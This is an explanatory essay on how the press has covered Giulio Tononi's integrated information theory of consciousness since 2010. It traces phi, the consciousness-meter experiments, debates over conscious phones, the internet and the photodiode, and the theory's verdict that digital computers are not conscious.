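# Press coverage of Giulio Tononi and integrated information theory since 2010

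## Carl Zimmer's 2010 profile and the theory it explained

Giulio Tononi is an Italian neuroscientist and psychiatrist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He is best known for integrated information theory (IIT), first published in 2004, which holds that consciousness is identical to integrated information in a physical system. A number called phi (Φ) measures how much integrated information a system has. The definition is not specific to neurons, so in principle it applies to people, animals and machines. Newspapers and magazines have given conflicting accounts of what the theory implies about machines. Some articles in 2012 and 2013 suggested that phones or the internet might be conscious, but Tononi and his co-authors later argued that digital computers are not.

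The New York Times introduced its readers to the theory on September 20, 2010, in a profile of Tononi by the science journalist Carl Zimmer (2010), headlined "Sizing Up Consciousness by Its Bits". Until then the press had known Tononi mainly as a sleep researcher. He was born in Trento in 1960, trained in psychiatry and neurobiology in Pisa, and published a book on consciousness with the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman in 2000. Zimmer wrote that Tononi's interest in the subject began when he was a teenager trying to understand ethics. He decided that responsibility depends on being conscious of one's actions, so he had to understand consciousness first. An early encounter with a patient in a vegetative state, who was awake but showed no sign of awareness, raised the practical question of whether the patient was in pain. Tononi told Zimmer that science had nothing to offer on that question.

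### Bits, integration and phi

Zimmer starts with Claude Shannon, the American engineer who measured information by how much uncertainty it removes. His main example, which Tononi had already used in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), is a photodiode, a light sensor that is either on or off. When the photodiode switches on, it rules out one of two possibilities, which gives one bit of information. For equally likely possibilities, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, so a throw of a die gives about 2.59 bits. A person looking at the same light also rules out every other scene, sound and thought they might have experienced. "If it's one out of trillions, then there's a lot," Tononi told Zimmer. Picking one state out of a trillion gives log₂(10¹²), or about 40 bits.

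Forty bits is not much by the standards of electronics, but Tononi used a camera to explain why the quantity of information is not enough for consciousness. A sensor chip made of a million two-state photodiodes has 2^1,000,000 possible states and so carries a million bits, yet, he wrote, "nobody would believe that the camera is conscious." The photodiodes do not affect one another. In Zimmer's version, one could cut the grid in two and the halves would still take the same picture. Dividing a brain has more effect. Surgeons sometimes cut the roughly 200 million fibers between the two hemispheres to relieve severe seizures, and Balduzzi and Tononi (2009) hold in *Qualia* that this splits consciousness itself, with each hemisphere seeing half of the visual field.

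Phi measures how much information a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. Tononi's 2004 method for calculating it starts by dividing the system into two parts, A and B. It replaces A's outputs with random noise, so that A runs through everything it could possibly do, and measures in bits how varied a set of responses this causes in B. It then does the same from B to A and adds the two figures. After repeating this for every other way of dividing the system in two, it picks the division across which the parts affect each other least, correcting for their size because a very small part can never exchange many bits. Phi is the number of bits for that division. The camera can be divided so that nothing passes between the two parts, so its phi is zero.

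Balduzzi and Tononi reworked the measure to apply to a system in one particular state. Two of their example networks each have four elements that can be on or off, which makes 16 possible states. In both, the current state could have come from only one earlier state, so the system rules out the other 15 and generates log₂(16) = 4 bits of information. The first network consists of two unconnected pairs, which separately account for all 4 bits, so phi is zero. In the second, each element turns on when it receives at least two signals, and the connections run across the whole network. Even the best division into parts leaves 2 bits unexplained, so phi is 2.

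Zimmer reported that connecting every element of a network to every other does not raise phi much, and gave Tononi's reason: "It's either all on, or all off." Elements that all receive the same signals all do the same thing, so the network has only two possible states, like one giant photodiode, however many elements it contains. In Tononi's 2004 simulations, networks tuned for the highest phi reached 74 bits. Each element had its own pattern of connections, but every element could reach every other. Uniform wiring lowered phi considerably, as did breaking the network into small modules. Zimmer's summary, that phi is highest when separate clusters of specialists are joined together, is fair.

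Zimmer's profile applied Tononi's theory to epileptic seizures. Some researchers had proposed that consciousness comes from neurons firing in synchrony, but in a seizure synchrony increases and the patient passes out. Tononi's theory predicts this loss of consciousness, because neurons that all fire together leave the brain few states to be in. Zimmer did not mention the cerebellum, which is arguably better evidence. It has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, yet removing it hardly affects consciousness. Tononi attributes this to patches of the cerebellum working largely independently of one another, as the photodiodes in a camera do.

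All this is the early form of the theory. *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, which uses phi to study groups, refers to "several successively refined versions" of the measure. The theory's starting point has also changed. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) begin with what they take to be the essential properties of every experience and translate these into requirements on a system's power to affect itself. They call their notion of information "orthogonal" to Shannon's, so they would no longer introduce the subject the way Zimmer did. They have also changed the rule for which sets of parts count as conscious. In 2004 these sets, which Tononi calls complexes, could overlap, so one element could belong to several, but by 2025 they could not.

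### The article and its witnesses

Zimmer opened with a scene from 2007. Tononi, on a stretcher before surgery, suggested that the anesthesiologist tie a band around his arm to keep the muscle-blocking drug out of it. He could then keep lifting a finger when asked, so they would know when he lost awareness. The anesthesiologist was not interested. Zimmer then turned to the prospect of a "consciousness meter", a device that would let doctors measure consciousness as easily as blood pressure.

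Zimmer wrote that Tononi and his colleagues might be able to build a consciousness meter if Tononi was right. Near the end of the article, Tononi was more cautious, saying that the theory needed more development before he worried about the best meter. Two days after the article appeared, the Kurzweil Library's summary, *Sizing Up Consciousness by Its Bits* (2010), dropped the "if" and opened with researchers adapting information theory "to build" a consciousness meter. Seton Hall University's blog summary, *Sizing Up Consciousness By Its Bits*, also led with the device.

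Zimmer quoted three other researchers. Christof Koch, then at Caltech, called IIT "the only really promising fundamental theory of consciousness." Steven Laureys of the University of Liège looked forward to "a consciousness index". Both were working with Tononi at the time, which Zimmer disclosed, though in Koch's case only well after the praise. The third, the philosopher David Chalmers, had no stated connection to the work. Zimmer introduced him as an example of "respectful skepticism", and Chalmers said that the theory did not solve the problem of consciousness but was "a useful starting point". Nobody in the article argued that the theory was wrong. That is not unusual for a newspaper profile of a scientist, but it meant readers could not learn from the article what a serious objection would look like.

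The most severe limitation reported in the article was the time needed to calculate phi exactly. Koch and Tononi had begun trying to determine phi for the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, but they expected only a rough approximation. "The lifetime of the universe isn't long enough" for an exact answer, Koch said. The 2004 recipe supports his claim because it requires checking every way to divide the neurons into two groups. For 302 neurons, there are 2³⁰¹ − 1 divisions, or about 4 × 10⁹⁰. A computer checking a trillion divisions a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁰ of them. The recipe also requires the same search for every subset of the neurons.

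### The magnetic pulse and the meter since 2010

Zimmer's main evidence was an experiment that Tononi and his colleagues had published earlier that year. They held a magnetic coil to volunteers' heads, triggered the neurons beneath it with a pulse, and recorded the response with a mesh of electrodes on the scalp. In people who were awake, activity spread in a complex pattern across large areas of the brain for 295 milliseconds. After a dose of the sedative midazolam, the response was simpler, covered a much smaller region and lasted 110 milliseconds. It grew richer again as the drug wore off.

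Zimmer wrongly gave the length of the pulse as a tenth of a second, which is several hundred times too long. In such experiments the current runs through the coil for a few hundred microseconds, according to Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*. A pulse as long as Zimmer's would have lasted nearly as long as the sedated brain's whole response.

The two durations are also weaker evidence than they seem. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) describes two ways in which the response changes when people lose consciousness. It can stay local, as it did under midazolam, or spread widely with every region doing much the same thing. Both occurred in one sleeping volunteer. A moderate pulse produced a brief, local response, while a stronger one set off activity in many regions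 that lasted a few hundred milliseconds. So a long echo doesn't guarantee consciousness, and what matters is how varied it is. That fits Tononi's reasoning about seizures, but it is not strong evidence for IIT in particular, since any theory that ties consciousness to widespread communication in the cortex would predict something similar.

Casali's group, which included Tononi and Laureys, turned the method into a score called the perturbational complexity index (PCI). They averaged the responses to many pulses, estimated which parts of the cortex responded significantly at each moment, and recorded the result as a grid of ones and zeros. Then they compressed the grid the way a computer compresses a file. A local response leaves the grid mostly zeros and a uniform one makes it repetitive, so both compress well. A widespread and varied response compresses poorly, so it scores high. In 32 healthy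 people who were awake, the index ranged from 0.44 to 0.67. In dreamless sleep or under one of three anesthetics, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.31. Six patients in a vegetative state scored between 0.19 and 0.31. Two patients with locked-in syndrome, who were aware but could communicate only by moving their eyes, scored between 0.51 and 0.62.

Later studies used larger groups. Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, tested the index on a benchmark group of 150 people who could report whether they had been conscious, then applied it to patients who could not. In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, a replication with 24 patients, 11 of the 12 in a minimally conscious state scored above the cutoff, a sensitivity of 92%. Four of the 11 patients whose behavior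 gave no sign of awareness also scored above it. These four may have been conscious without showing it, which is what a consciousness meter is meant to detect, or they may be false alarms. Without a report from the patient, there is no independent way to tell.

The index is slower than the device in Zimmer's article. He imagined an anesthesiologist sending a pulse every few seconds and seeing the answer instantly. Ziemann and colleagues note that a clean recording typically takes more than a hundred pulses, so at that pace a reading would take several minutes.

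The index also does not measure phi. Researchers do not calculate it by dividing the brain into parts and looking for the weakest link, and the score is a ratio, not a number of bits. Casali and colleagues wrote that the theoretical measures work only for simple simulated systems or under highly restrictive assumptions. *Are we ever aware of concepts?*, a comparison of theories of consciousness, describes the earlier studies of sleepers and patients as only "indirectly based" on phi. One advantage is that a doctor can use the index without believing the theory. But Tononi told Zimmer that he would not limit a meter to humans, and the index is little help beyond them. Its cutoff comes from people who could say whether they had been conscious, and researchers have no comparable group of worms or computers on which to calibrate it.

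### What Zimmer left out

In a companion blog post, *What Is It Like To Be A Bat?* (2010), Zimmer covered a part of the theory that did not fit in the newspaper. He described Tononi's attempt to explain the quality of an experience, such as what makes red look different from blue, as well as its amount. Balduzzi and Tononi had proposed that each experience is a shape in an abstract space with one axis for every possible state of the system. The height of the shape is phi. A waking person's experiences change shape from moment to moment while the height stays about the same. Zimmer's title comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that no amount of objective knowledge about bats would reveal what echolocation is like for them. Tononi's approach might at least let researchers compare shapes and find out whether a bat's echolocation resembles human sight or human hearing.

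Zimmer wrote that scientists might someday reconstruct these shapes by recording brain activity. According to Balduzzi and Tononi, recordings would not be enough. The shape also depends on how the elements are connected, so two systems with identical activity can have different experiences.

Zimmer wrote very little about machines in either piece. In the article, he contrasted photodiodes and cameras with the brain, and mentioned computer files and cellphone calls as things that people measure in bits. He did not ask whether a computer could be conscious, or mention the idea, which other journalists took up later, that a photodiode might be slightly conscious. He discussed the theory's wider consequences for animals, which Tononi expected to prove conscious in different degrees, and ended with the possibility that even *C. elegans* has a little consciousness.

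Tononi had already addressed machines in the abstract of his 2004 paper, which lists among the theory's implications that consciousness is a fundamental quantity, that it comes in degrees, that infants and animals have it, and that "it should be possible to build conscious artifacts." Zimmer reported the claims about degrees and animals but left out the one about artifacts. His camera example still suggested that a machine could be conscious. Under the theory, the camera isn't conscious because its photodiodes do not interact, not because it is a machine.

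## Phones, photodiodes and the internet in coverage from 2011 to 2014

Two years before Zimmer's profile, Tononi wrote about conscious machines for IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for engineers. His co-author was Christof Koch, the Caltech neuroscientist who later praised the theory in Zimmer's article. In *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, Koch and Tononi (2008) predicted that people would "eventually" create consciousness artificially.

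They argued by elimination. For each ability that people associate with consciousness, they looked for someone who is conscious without it. Dreamers take in almost nothing of the world and can hardly move. A patient known as H.M. could form no new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, and some stroke patients lose language. If a machine needs only what a person needs to be conscious, it can do without senses, memory, language and emotions. They thought the remaining requirement was integrated information, which they took to mean a single system with a very large number of possible states.

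### A test for conscious machines

Koch and Tononi's test was to show a machine a picture and ask for a short description. In their example, a frame from the film *Repo Man*, a person sees one man pointing a gun at another, notices the bottles on the shelves, and says that somebody is robbing a liquor store. A machine would pass if a human judge could not tell its answers from a person's, whatever the picture. Koch and Tononi expected that software would soon label thousands of objects in photographs and still be far from conscious.

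They returned to the idea in June 2011, a few months after IBM's Watson beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy*. In *A Test for Consciousness*, published in Scientific American, the question for the machine became "What's wrong with this picture?" One version inserts objects into several photographs so that they make sense in all but one, which might show a hammer hanging in midair or a potted plant in place of a keyboard. Another blacks out a strip down the middle of each photograph, so that the machine can't simply match colors and textures across the join, and then shuffles the left and right sides. The machine has to find the only pair that belongs together.

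Both tests examine behavior, while phi depends on a system's wiring. Koch and Tononi connected the two with a prediction about engineering. A machine made of separate modules would need countless modules to notice, for example, that a giant banana does not belong next to a gas station, and nobody could build them all in advance. So a machine that passed would have to be highly integrated, and they wrote that it would share "the gift of consciousness". AI models that accept images now answer such questions routinely, without anyone having written a module for each object. By the 2011 reasoning, these models ought to be conscious. But Tononi and Koch later weakened the test themselves. The published version of their paper *Consciousness* (2015) points out that a feed-forward network, whose phi is zero, can imitate any network with loops for a limited number of steps, so the two would give the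 same answers about the same pictures.

Koch and Tononi's articles were also less clear about ordinary computers than their later statements. The blog Conscious Entities (2008) observed that the IEEE Spectrum argument seemed to make consciousness "irreducibly analogue", but that Koch and Tononi did not say so. In 2011 they wrote that the bits in a computer's memory are too independent of one another for a high phi, but that computers would reach high levels of integrated information if the connections among their transistors and memory elements were complex enough. A journalist who read this had good reason to report that IIT allowed for conscious computers.

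### Silicon chips, light beams and the internet

In 2012, Science News' *Enriched with Information* said that if Tononi was right, any suitably organized system could be conscious, "whether it's made of nerve cells, silicon chips or light beams". The article suggested that scientists might one day test a tornado, the internet or "2050's iPhone". It also said that the interesting question might become how conscious a thing is, rather than whether it is conscious at all.

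Its evidence from outside the brain came from simulated animals, or "animats". In *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* (2011), Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues, including Koch and Tononi, bred animats in a computer to get through a maze. Each animat had sensors, a way of moving and some memory. They were poor at the task until about generation 14,000. By generation 49,000 they were fast, and their phi had risen along with their performance. This suggests that integrated wiring is useful for getting through mazes, but it is evidence about consciousness only for someone who already accepts that phi measures consciousness. The researchers also calculated phi only for the animats' simulated networks, not for the chips running the simulation.

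Science News gave more space to doubts about the theory than Zimmer had. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, liked Tononi's basic insight but did not accept that integrated information actually is consciousness. He pointed out that the only systems known to produce consciousness are biological. His team had also calculated a related quantity, causal density, for two brain regions in seven volunteers given the anesthetic propofol, and it unexpectedly rose when they lost consciousness. Seth said that integration might still have fallen across the brain as a whole.

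Koch's book *Consciousness: Confessions of a Romantic Reductionist* also came out in 2012, and the internet became the standard example in interviews about it. In an interview with Steve Paulson for The Atlantic, Koch said that consciousness depends on how the parts of a brain interact, not on what they are made of, so replicating the interactions "in silicon on a computer" would in principle produce consciousness too. He said the internet, with billions of computers that each had billions of transistors, might feel sad one day and happy the next. When Paulson asked whether he was serious about those words, Koch made the weaker claim that the internet could in principle have conscious states of some kind. Gizmodo's *The Internet Has Feelings, Too* repeated the remark about sad and happy days but omitted the weaker claim, although its full headline ended in "Maybe".

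In September, Slate published Dan Falk's *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?* (2012), which repeated an estimate from Koch's book. Several billion computers with hundreds of millions of transistors each have about 10¹⁸ transistors in total, a thousand times the number of synapses in a human brain. "Even today it might 'feel like something' to be the Internet," Koch told Falk. Under IIT, this count is very little evidence of consciousness, since the million photodiodes in Tononi's camera have a phi of zero. Falk mentioned that a conscious system must be connected in the right way, and Koch said that the internet's connections were very different from the brain's. But the article never mentions Tononi, phi or integrated information, so readers could not judge from it whether the internet might be conscious.

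Falk found two skeptics. The philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed that the internet was "the right kind of stuff" for a mind but thought it extremely unlikely to be one, because it had not been designed for the purposes that shaped brains. The physicist Sean Carroll made a similar point about natural selection. Neither was criticizing IIT, which requires no evolutionary history. Brain Pickings presented the idea without qualifications in the headline of a 2012 article, *How Consciousness Evolved and Why a Planetary “Übermind” Is Inevitable*.

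Koch was sometimes more careful. In *Christof Koch on Free Will, the Singularity and the Quest to Crack Consciousness*, an email interview with the science journalist John Horgan for Scientific American, he said a theory of consciousness would have to give an answer about iPhones and the internet, as well as newborn babies, frogs and flies. He did not say what the answer would be. The idea of a conscious internet came up again in November 2013, in Brandon Keim's interview with Koch for Wired. A decade later, Nautilus counted it among Koch's "distinctly speculative" ideas.

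Koch was the interviewee in all of these pieces. Science News quoted Tononi at length, mainly on what experience is like, but the article's lines about phones and the internet are the magazine's own. Much of what the public heard about IIT and machines in these years was therefore Koch's version, given in a conversational style when he had a book to discuss.

The psychologist Gary Marcus went further on actual machines in The New Yorker in June 2013. He wrote that IBM's Watson and Google's cat detector, a neural network that had learned to recognize cats in images, would have a relatively high phi. Tononi and Koch later gave the opposite answer for the cat detector, listing networks that find "faces or cats in images" among their examples of feed-forward networks with zero phi. But Marcus may not have been wrong under the theory as it stood when he wrote. Tononi's 2004 method adds together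 the effects that two parts of a system have on each other, so a network in which signals run only one way can still score above zero. "Relatively high" was a guess in any case, because nobody can calculate phi exactly for a network of that size. As for Watson, the 2011 article had used "a roomful of IBM supercomputers" as its example of machines that cannot make sense of a scene, and Koch told Nautilus in 2014 that it does not feel like anything to be Watson.

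### Searle and the conscious photodiode

The most prominent attack on the theory in the general press came from the philosopher John Searle, who reviewed Koch's book in The New York Review of Books in January 2013. Searle argued that information, like money, exists only because people treat things in a certain way, whereas mountains exist whatever anyone thinks. A computer's electrical states, on this view, carry information only for someone who interprets them. Consciousness does not depend on an observer, he argued, so information cannot explain it. He also objected to panpsychism, writing that consciousness cannot be spread over the universe "like a thin veneer of jam" because there has to be a point where one person's ends and another's begins.

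Koch and Tononi replied in a letter that March. They agreed that consciousness exists independently of any observer and said their own theory started there. Information in their theory, unlike Shannon's, consists of "differences that make a difference" to the system itself, so it depends on how the system's parts affect one another and not on what anyone reads into them. On panpsychism, they said that only "local maxima" of integrated information exist, meaning that a set of elements is conscious only if no overlapping set has a higher phi. When two people talk, each brain is far more integrated than the pair, so there are two conscious minds and no third one combining them. They wrote that the United States has no consciousness of its own for the same reason.

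Koch had told Slate that each computer feels nothing but that the internet as a whole might feel something. Under the rule of local maxima, that is possible only if the internet as a whole is more integrated than any single computer connected to it, and Koch gave no reason to think so. The letter mentions the iPhone and the internet as things that a careless panpsychist might consider conscious, but it works out the answer only for the United States.

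In his answer, Searle quoted Tononi's statement in a December 2008 paper that a photodiode "enjoys exactly 1 bit of consciousness". He called this a stunning claim and thought it looked like a reductio ad absurdum of any theory that implied it. He did not mention that six months before that paper, Koch and Tononi had written in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that the photodiode "does not consciously 'see' anything". Searle took the examples of personal computers and smart phones from Koch's book, along with a passage in which even protons and neutrons have some integrated information. He also quoted Koch's description of the theory as "an elaborate version of panpsychism" and the sentence "The entire cosmos is suffused with sentience." Searle said he would assume the two men agreed about everything, which allowed him to attribute Koch's statements to Tononi as well.

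Koch and Tononi did not mention the photodiode in their letter, although Searle was right that their theory at the time made it conscious. Searle ignored local maxima, which were their answer to his point about where one consciousness ends and another begins. He also repeated that the information in a photodiode depends on an observer. He did not explain why that should be true of information as Koch and Tononi defined it, given that one part of a circuit switches another on whether or not anybody knows what the circuit is for.

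Searle's last objection would still apply even if integrated information could be defined without reference to an observer. He questioned why a system that has it should feel anything. The letter gives no argument on this point. According to IIT, consciousness and integrated information are identical, and a better definition of information will not persuade a reader who finds that implausible. The exchange went no further in the magazine. Consciousness researchers scheduled an online discussion of it for later in 2013, but Searle had to cancel, according to The ASSC Forum (2013).

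Koch later told Nautilus that his description of the cosmos as "suffused with sentience" was "a beautiful turn of phrase" that he probably should not have used, and that he had only meant that consciousness is much more widespread than people think. He did not give up panpsychism, and described IIT as a more scientific form of it.

### Aaronson's circuit

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then at MIT, was the first of these critics to test the theory by calculating phi. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist* (May 2014), he listed popular articles on IIT from The New York Times, Scientific American, IEEE Spectrum and The New Yorker and complained that none of them gave "the meat", the definition of integrated information. This is a little harsh, since the 2011 article does describe phi in words, as the information a system has beyond that of its parts, though nobody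 could calculate phi from that description. The journalists were not solely to blame, because Koch and Tononi had written the IEEE Spectrum article themselves. Aaronson had trouble finding a clear definition even in the technical papers.

His counterexample used the 2004 recipe, which involves finding the division of a system into parts that affect each other least. The system has n elements, each holding a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime larger than n. At each step, the numbers become the coefficients of a polynomial, and its values at n points replace them, keeping only the remainders after division by p. If three elements hold a, b and c, their new values are the remainders of a + b + c, a + 2b + 4c and a + 3b + 9c, so every new value depends on every old one.

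However one divides such a system, each part affects the other as much as is mathematically possible. If the smaller part has m elements, the effect is m log₂ p bits in each direction, or 2m log₂ p bits in total. Tononi's correction for size divides this by m, which gives 2 log₂ p for every division. Because all the divisions tie, the method does not determine which one to use, and phi has no definite value. Aaronson broke the tie by computing only the first half of the new values and storing each of them twice. One division into two equal halves then has the lowest value, and phi is (n/2) log₂ p, half of all the information the system can hold. He found it disturbing that making the system less integrated had produced this large, definite phi.

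Aaronson suggested n = 10¹⁴, which he thought existing computers could handle. Phi would then be more than 2 × 10¹⁵ bits. A brain of 100 billion neurons, each either on or off, can hold at most 10¹¹ bits, so the circuit's phi would be at least 20,000 times the brain's. Yet the circuit only evaluates polynomials, which CD and DVD players do to correct errors. Aaronson anticipated the reply that real logic gates connect to only a few others. In some error-correcting codes, each output depends on only a few inputs, and he argued that these codes mix information across the whole system nearly as well.

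Tononi replied within days, in a 14-page essay that Aaronson published with his permission. He noted that Aaronson had not used the latest version of phi, which Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi had published that month in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), but he did not rely on this objection. According to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi agreed that a large network of XOR gates would be conscious, and said that even a flat square grid of them would be. An XOR gate is one of the simplest parts of a digital circuit, and outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Aaronson estimated that the phi of a grid grows with the square root of the number of gates, since cutting a grid of a million gates in half severs about a thousand connections. A line of a million gates can be split by cutting one connection, so it has a tiny phi and would not be conscious.

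Tononi defended the conscious grid by arguing that science often overturns common sense, such as the belief that the Sun goes around the Earth. He wrote that a theory of consciousness should be judged by established facts, such as the fact that people stay conscious without a cerebellum, as IIT would predict. Aaronson answered that nobody knows the cerebellum to be unconscious in the sense Tononi needed, because it might have an experience of its own that the person cannot report. Most people dismiss this possibility as absurd, but they find a conscious grid at least as absurd, so Aaronson argued that Tononi could not rely on common sense about the cerebellum while rejecting it about the grid.

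This is a serious problem for IIT, because the cerebellum is among the best evidence for the theory. Tononi could reply that people report on their own consciousness before and after losing the cerebellum, and that no one can collect such reports from a grid. But those reports show only that the person's consciousness does not depend on the cerebellum. Aaronson's own standard has a weakness too, since common sense about which things are conscious has changed before and differs between cultures. He applied it only to cases he considered clear, and compared this to checking a thermometer against ice and boiling water. If the thermometer shows that the ice is hotter, one replaces the thermometer. The philosopher Ned Block still cited Aaronson's post about Tononi's reply in *States of mind* (Block, 2024), his review of a new book by Koch for *Science*.

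In the same month as this exchange, Tononi and Koch (2014) wrote in *Consciousness* that digital computers "would experience next to nothing", even while running a faithful simulation of a human brain. Under the theory, a grid of gates could still be conscious, because phi depends on how the gates are physically connected and not on what they compute.

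## How the theory's verdict against digital computers was reported

The theory's verdict against digital computers concerns their circuits, not the programs they run. Reporters who left this out could make the theory seem more or less compatible with machine consciousness than it is.

### Loops, simulations and transistors

The simplest case is a feed-forward system, in which signals run only from input to output. Outside inputs completely determine its first layer, and its last layer has no effect on the rest, so neither can belong to a conscious whole. Removing them leaves a new first layer and a new last layer with the same problem, and so on until nothing remains. Tononi and Koch concluded that such a system has a phi of zero however well it performs. It could pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a judge that it is human, without feeling anything.

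Their examples were deep-learning networks that label images, read zip codes and detect credit card fraud. But those networks are usually programs, and the processors that run them contain loops, because a processor keeps storing results and reading them back. By Tononi and Koch's own principle, one should analyze the processor. Likewise, whether a chatbot's language model has loops in its network makes no difference under IIT if the model runs on an ordinary chip. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* makes this easy to miss, because it requires "physical cause-effect power" but accepts feedback loops "whether neural or computational".

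Tononi and Koch argued that a simulated brain is not conscious, just as a simulated star does not bend space-time around the computer running it. They acknowledged that the computer itself is as real as a brain, so one still has to work out how its transistors affect one another. In the abstract they describe the theory as "implying" the verdict, but in the body of the paper they only "suspect" that a computer would break down into many tiny systems with low phi. They had hedged in the same way in their 2014 preprint.

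Their reason was that each component on a chip exchanges signals with only a few others. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gates in Aaronson's grid have connections just as sparse, and Tononi had agreed in May 2014 that the grid would be conscious. The overall layout must matter too, but the paper does not analyze the layout of any actual computer.

An endnote in the paper addresses the possibility of a conscious internet, which Koch had discussed with journalists in 2012. According to the note, someone could in principle give the world's computers a high phi by making each one more or less likely to switch on depending on how many others were on, but this is "certainly not the way the Internet works right now."

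### A four-unit system and its simulator

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Tononi and Koch, tested the suspicion with a calculation. They compared a system of four on-off units with a 117-unit computer that simulates it. A rule determines which state of the small system follows which. Some of the computer's units hold the simulated state, and others hold a program that encodes the rule. A multiplexer, a switch that selects among several inputs, combines the two to find the next state, and a clock controls when the computer copies that state back and starts again. The computer needs eight updates for each step of the original system, but it goes through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

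Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) summarized the results in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*. The theory now uses two quantities. Lowercase phi determines which sets of units form a conscious whole, or complex, and capital phi gives the amount of consciousness. The four units form one complex, and its capital phi is high for its size. The computer as a whole has a lowercase phi of zero, so it is not a complex. It breaks up into 24 small complexes, each with a capital phi of 6 or less. The theory therefore allows traces of consciousness inside a computer, much as it does in a photodiode with a memory, but none that belongs to the computer as a whole.

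The researchers then replaced the four-unit system with one that followed a different rule and had a very different causal structure. The computer needed only a new program, and its own causal structure stayed simple and much the same.

IIT analyzes a system at the scale where phi is highest, which in a brain may be neurons rather than molecules, so one could try treating a computer's whole registers or processors as units instead of single transistors. Marshall and colleagues reported that this does not change the theory's verdict. The larger units that meet the theory's requirements do not match the steps of the simulation, and signals still have to pass through bottlenecks, which divide the system into parts that hardly affect one another.

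Nobody can calculate phi for a chip with billions of transistors, so Marshall and colleagues instead argued that one can enlarge their computer indefinitely, until it can simulate anything, without removing the features that break it up. That is plausible for the classic von Neumann design, in which a processor fetches instructions and data from memory, and they limited their conclusion to such machines. They did not analyze the chips that run large AI models, which carry out many operations in parallel. Parallel operation need not raise phi, since units that do not interact are like the photodiodes in a camera.

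### Brain-like hardware and the functionalist reply

The verdict exempts neuromorphic hardware, whose physical circuits copy the organization of a nervous system instead of running a program that describes it. Tononi and Koch saw no reason why such a machine could not one day approach a human level of consciousness. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a later paper on the theory, also states that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as people are.

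It is unclear how soon this exception will matter. Marshall and colleagues proposed to analyze a model of a neuromorphic computer, but they noted that the calculation would be much harder, because neuromorphic machines lack the bottlenecks that allow shortcuts in calculating phi. The theory is therefore easiest to apply to the machines it rules out. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes in the book manuscript *AI and Consciousness* that even "neuromorphic" computing "isn't very neuromorphic".

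Functionalists reject the verdict because they think a good enough simulation leaves out nothing that matters. They think consciousness is like adding, which is something a system does, so a simulated calculator gives real sums. Tononi and Koch have already identified consciousness with physical cause and effect, so they think simulating it is like simulating rain, which makes nothing wet. The comparison with a simulated star illustrates their view but gives functionalists no reason to adopt it.

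In a well-known thought experiment by Chalmers, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person's behavior never changes, and they go on saying that colors look as vivid as before. Under IIT, the person stays conscious if the chips preserve the brain's causal structure. But if each chip is a small computer running a program, phi may fall, and the person could end up describing experiences they no longer have. Chalmers found this very hard to believe. IIT's supporters can accept it because they hold that what a system does is never enough to show that it is conscious.

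The calculation for the 117-unit computer shows that two systems can do the same thing with very different phi. Concluding that their experiences differ also requires assuming that phi measures experience, which functionalists deny. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) similarly separates the mathematical side of IIT, which defines phi, from the philosophical side, which implies that functionalism is false. An accurate news report would therefore present "computers are not conscious" as an implication of one theory, not as a finding.

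### From the iPhone to the Japanese toilet

Magazines did not explain the verdict clearly at first. In 2014, the Nautilus interviewer asked Koch, "How can a computer or the Internet be conscious?", which presupposes that they can be.

John Horgan had a better opportunity to report the verdict in 2015, when he attended a two-day workshop on IIT at New York University. Tononi spoke there for 90 minutes and Koch for an hour. Horgan wrote that their talks followed their 2015 paper, whose abstract contains the verdict on computers. Yet the introduction to his Scientific American column, *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?*, began "Is an iPhone conscious?" and answered that it may be, if it has phi. Horgan quoted a long, difficult passage about "conceptual structure" from the paper, but he never mentioned its conclusion that digital computers are not conscious, even when they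 simulate a brain, or that this conclusion depended on the hardware.

The column probably left readers thinking that the theory attributes consciousness to machines more readily than it does. Horgan explained panpsychism through Koch's suggestion that even a proton can have phi, and gave much space to Aaronson, who spoke at the workshop as the "official IIT skeptic" and repeated his argument about the conscious grid. Tononi responded, "We have to be prepared to be extremely surprised." Horgan was right to report this, because the theory does imply that the grid would be conscious. But without the theory's verdict against ordinary computers, readers could easily assume that a laptop, which contains far more gates than most grids one might draw, would be conscious too.

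Horgan also wrote that scans of locked-in patients had revealed higher phi in those with other signs of consciousness. Those scores came from the perturbational complexity index, not phi. Horgan admitted that he found the theory baffling and might have got things wrong, and he invited corrections.

Koch himself gave the clearest popular account of the verdict in *Proust among the Machines* (2019), an article for the December issue of Scientific American that is online as *Will Machines Ever Become Conscious?*. The online text has changed since then and now mentions ChatGPT o1 and Claude. The 2019 introduction said that computers "could approach" human-level intelligence within our lifetimes, but the current version opens by saying that this future "is here". Koch's view of consciousness was already firm in 2019, when he published a book subtitled *Why Consciousness Is Widespread but Can't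 Be Computed*.

In the current text, Koch does explain that the verdict concerns hardware. He says that one has to analyze a computer's transistors, wires and diodes, and that phi stays the same whether the software "calculates taxes or simulates the brain." A simulated person, according to Koch, would feel "as much as the software running on a fancy Japanese toilet—nothing." Near the end of this discussion, he adds that neuromorphic hardware could in principle achieve human-level consciousness.

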